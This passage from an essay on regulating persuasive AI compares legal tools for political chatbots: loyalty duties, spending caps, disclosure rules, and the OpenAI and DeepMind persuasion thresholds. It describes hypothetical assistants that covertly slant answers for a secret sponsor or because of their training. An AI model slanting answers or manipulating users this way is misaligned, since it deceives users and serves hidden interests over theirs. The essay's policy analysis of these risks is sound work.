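A duty of loyalty avoids this problem because it depends on whose interests the AI serves. Lawyers and trustees already owe such a duty to the people they act for. The legal scholar Jack Balkin has proposed treating some online companies as "information fiduciaries". Under such a duty, the maker of a general assistant couldn't take a campaign's money to slant the assistant's answers, because that would put the campaign's interests ahead of the user's. The campaign's own chatbot wouldn't break the duty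 unless it presented itself as the voter's adviser.

Being loyal is different from not manipulating. A chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help a smoker quit may be perfectly loyal to him even though it manipulates him. Conversely, a financial adviser might recommend a fund because it pays her a commission, while describing the fund to her client completely and fairly. If she hides the commission she is disloyal, even though her arguments may all be good.

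The duty gives a loyal assistant less guidance when a user doesn't know what he wants. Some voters want a balanced summary, and others want reasons to believe what they already believe, as in the market for rationalizations that Dan Williams describes. An assistant that gives the second group those reasons is loyal to their wishes but may not be loyal to their interests.

### Limits on scale

The rules discussed so far apply to single conversations. In *Sophistry on Steroids?*, McKenna argues that the main danger is that a few companies could control so many of these conversations. He sets aside lies and malicious users, and assumes that companies use AI only to offer real arguments for conclusions that they accept or would like people to accept.

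No one person can think of every argument about taxes or vaccines, so people depend on friends, newspapers, think tanks and universities to supply them. McKenna calls this supply the "marketplace of arguments". It works well when it offers a fairly representative sample of the arguments on each side. An AI, like the ancient sophists, will argue for almost any conclusion, but it can produce huge numbers of arguments within minutes. Because very few companies can afford to build and run the leading models, those companies could decide which arguments most people hear.

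This would be a problem even if every argument were sound. A voter who gets one-sided facts from a chatbot may hear the other side from his neighbours, but not if the same chatbot has been advising them. McKenna's worry therefore gives a sceptic a reason to regulate persuasive AI without distinguishing good arguments from bad ones. The worry is somewhat weaker when companies let anyone download their models, but running such a model for millions of voters would still take a lot of money.

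A regulator could cap how much a campaign spends on AI persuasion, require assistants to give rival campaigns equal access, or prevent one company from dominating the market. Britain already has a comparable rule for older media, which bans paid political advertising on television and radio even when it is accurate. An animal-rights group challenged the ban after it blocked the group's advertisement about the treatment of primates. In 2013 the European Court of Human Rights upheld the ban by nine votes to eight, partly because it kept wealthy groups from dominating public debate.

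American courts are much less willing to accept limits like these. In 1976 the Supreme Court struck down limits on campaign spending and rejected the idea that the government may restrict some people's speech to give others a relatively stronger voice. The objection has some merit, because a cap reduces the number of voters who hear good arguments as well as bad ones.

A cap on spending or conversations at least doesn't require officials to judge what a fair sample of arguments would be. McKenna admits that people will disagree about that, since each side usually thinks the balance of arguments favours its own position. A duty to present a "representative" set of arguments would leave a regulator to settle those disagreements.

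### Thresholds for persuasive power

A sceptic could also regulate the models themselves by setting a level of persuasive power at which extra safeguards become compulsory. OpenAI once had such a threshold. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, rated models on how well they could change people's beliefs, regardless of whether they used good arguments or tricks. A "medium" model could do this about as effectively as typical human-written content, and a "critical" one could persuade almost anyone to act against their own natural interest.

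OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework in April 2025. The revised version focused on risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and that met other criteria, such as being measurable. OpenAI said it would instead address persuasion through the Model Spec, its restrictions on political campaigning and its investigations of influence operations. This makes sense if persuasion causes harm gradually. But the change replaced a measurement of what a model can do with rules about how people may use it, which don't help much if somebody steals the model.

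Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a level for "harmful manipulation" to its Frontier Safety Framework in September 2025. A model reaches this level if people could misuse it to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, and so cause severe harm on a large scale. In November 2025 Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the level. The evaluation by Akbulut and colleagues, published in 2026, is part of the same effort.

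The two companies' thresholds differ less in practice than their wording suggests. Google's refers to manipulation, but Akbulut and colleagues' measure of efficacy counts changes of mind however the model brings them about. Google's requirement of severe harm makes more difference, since it would exclude a model that was extremely good at talking people out of conspiracy theories. OpenAI's old ratings could have classed that model as dangerous for its persuasiveness alone.

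Neither threshold would catch the driving-charge chatbot, because thresholds apply to a model's abilities, not to how a campaign uses them. The table shows how each rule applies to the two versions of the chatbot.

| Rule | Campaign's own chatbot | Assistant with a secret sponsor |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Allowed: no significant harm | Allowed: no significant harm |
| Sunstein's right, starting with money | Allowed | Allowed |
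| Anthropic's constitution | Probably allowed as open advocacy | Caught |
| OpenAI's ban on campaigning (2025) | Caught | Missed: it binds customers, not OpenAI |
| Ban on false statements | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disclosure of AI and sponsor | Allowed | Caught |
| Liability for harm | Caught only if a court finds a harm | Caught only if a court finds a harm |
| Duty of loyalty | Allowed unless it poses as an adviser | Caught |
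| Limits on scale | Caught only above the limit | Caught only above the limit |
| Capability thresholds | Missed | Missed |

The secret sponsor is fairly easy to catch without the line, because a disclosure rule is enough. Most of these rules also get the campaign's own chatbot right, if we assume it should be legal. The hardest case, which the table leaves out, is a general assistant that slants its answers because of how its developers trained it. It has no sponsor to disclose, and its developers may sincerely believe that it serves its users. Anthropic's rule against selective emphasis covers this case but relies on the line.

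### "Misleading", "disloyal" and other names for the line

A sceptic could extend the ban on false statements to misleading ones, which might cover an assistant that slants its answers. But an official would then have to decide which omitted facts mattered and what the voter could reasonably have expected to hear. Breakey asks almost the same questions to identify rational manipulation. So a ban on misleading statements would restore part of the line, although it would leave out pressure and emotional appeals. European courts already judge whether accurate advertisements mislead the average consumer, which is some evidence that the concept is workable. Letting them judge campaigns this way would be riskier, because voters disagree much more about which facts matter than hotel guests do about whether compulsory fees matter.

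A rule against "disloyal" AI depends less on the line between persuasion and manipulation, since a court can often establish a conflict of interest by finding out who paid whom. But the court needs that line again when a company claims that it slanted its answers for the user's own good.

Disclosure rules, spending caps and capability thresholds don't mention manipulation, but people may still rely on the line when they ask for exemptions. McKenna imagines public health officials who use persuasive AI to encourage people to take a new vaccine, because herd immunity requires a very high vaccination rate. Suppose the officials ask for an exemption from a cap on AI persuasion. If they argue that their chatbot gives accurate information and answers objections fairly, they are appealing to something like the line. If they argue that vaccination is a good cause, they are asking the regulator to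 approve of their goal, and people who distrust the vaccine will object.

McKenna thinks such disputes would arise under any set of conditions for the acceptable use of persuasive AI, because people will disagree about whether a given use meets them. He may be too pessimistic about the simplest conditions. Opponents of a vaccine can check how much the health ministry spent, and whether its chatbot carried the ministry's name, without first agreeing with the ministry about side effects. They are much less likely to agree with it on whether the chatbot presented the side effects fairly.

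A consistent sceptic could refuse every exemption and apply the cap to the ministry and its opponents alike. This would be even-handed, but it would restrict a careful answer about side effects exactly as much as an invented statistic. The main harm to free speech from doing without the line is that a law can't restrict any persuasion without restricting all of it. With even a rough definition of manipulation, the law could leave other persuasion alone.
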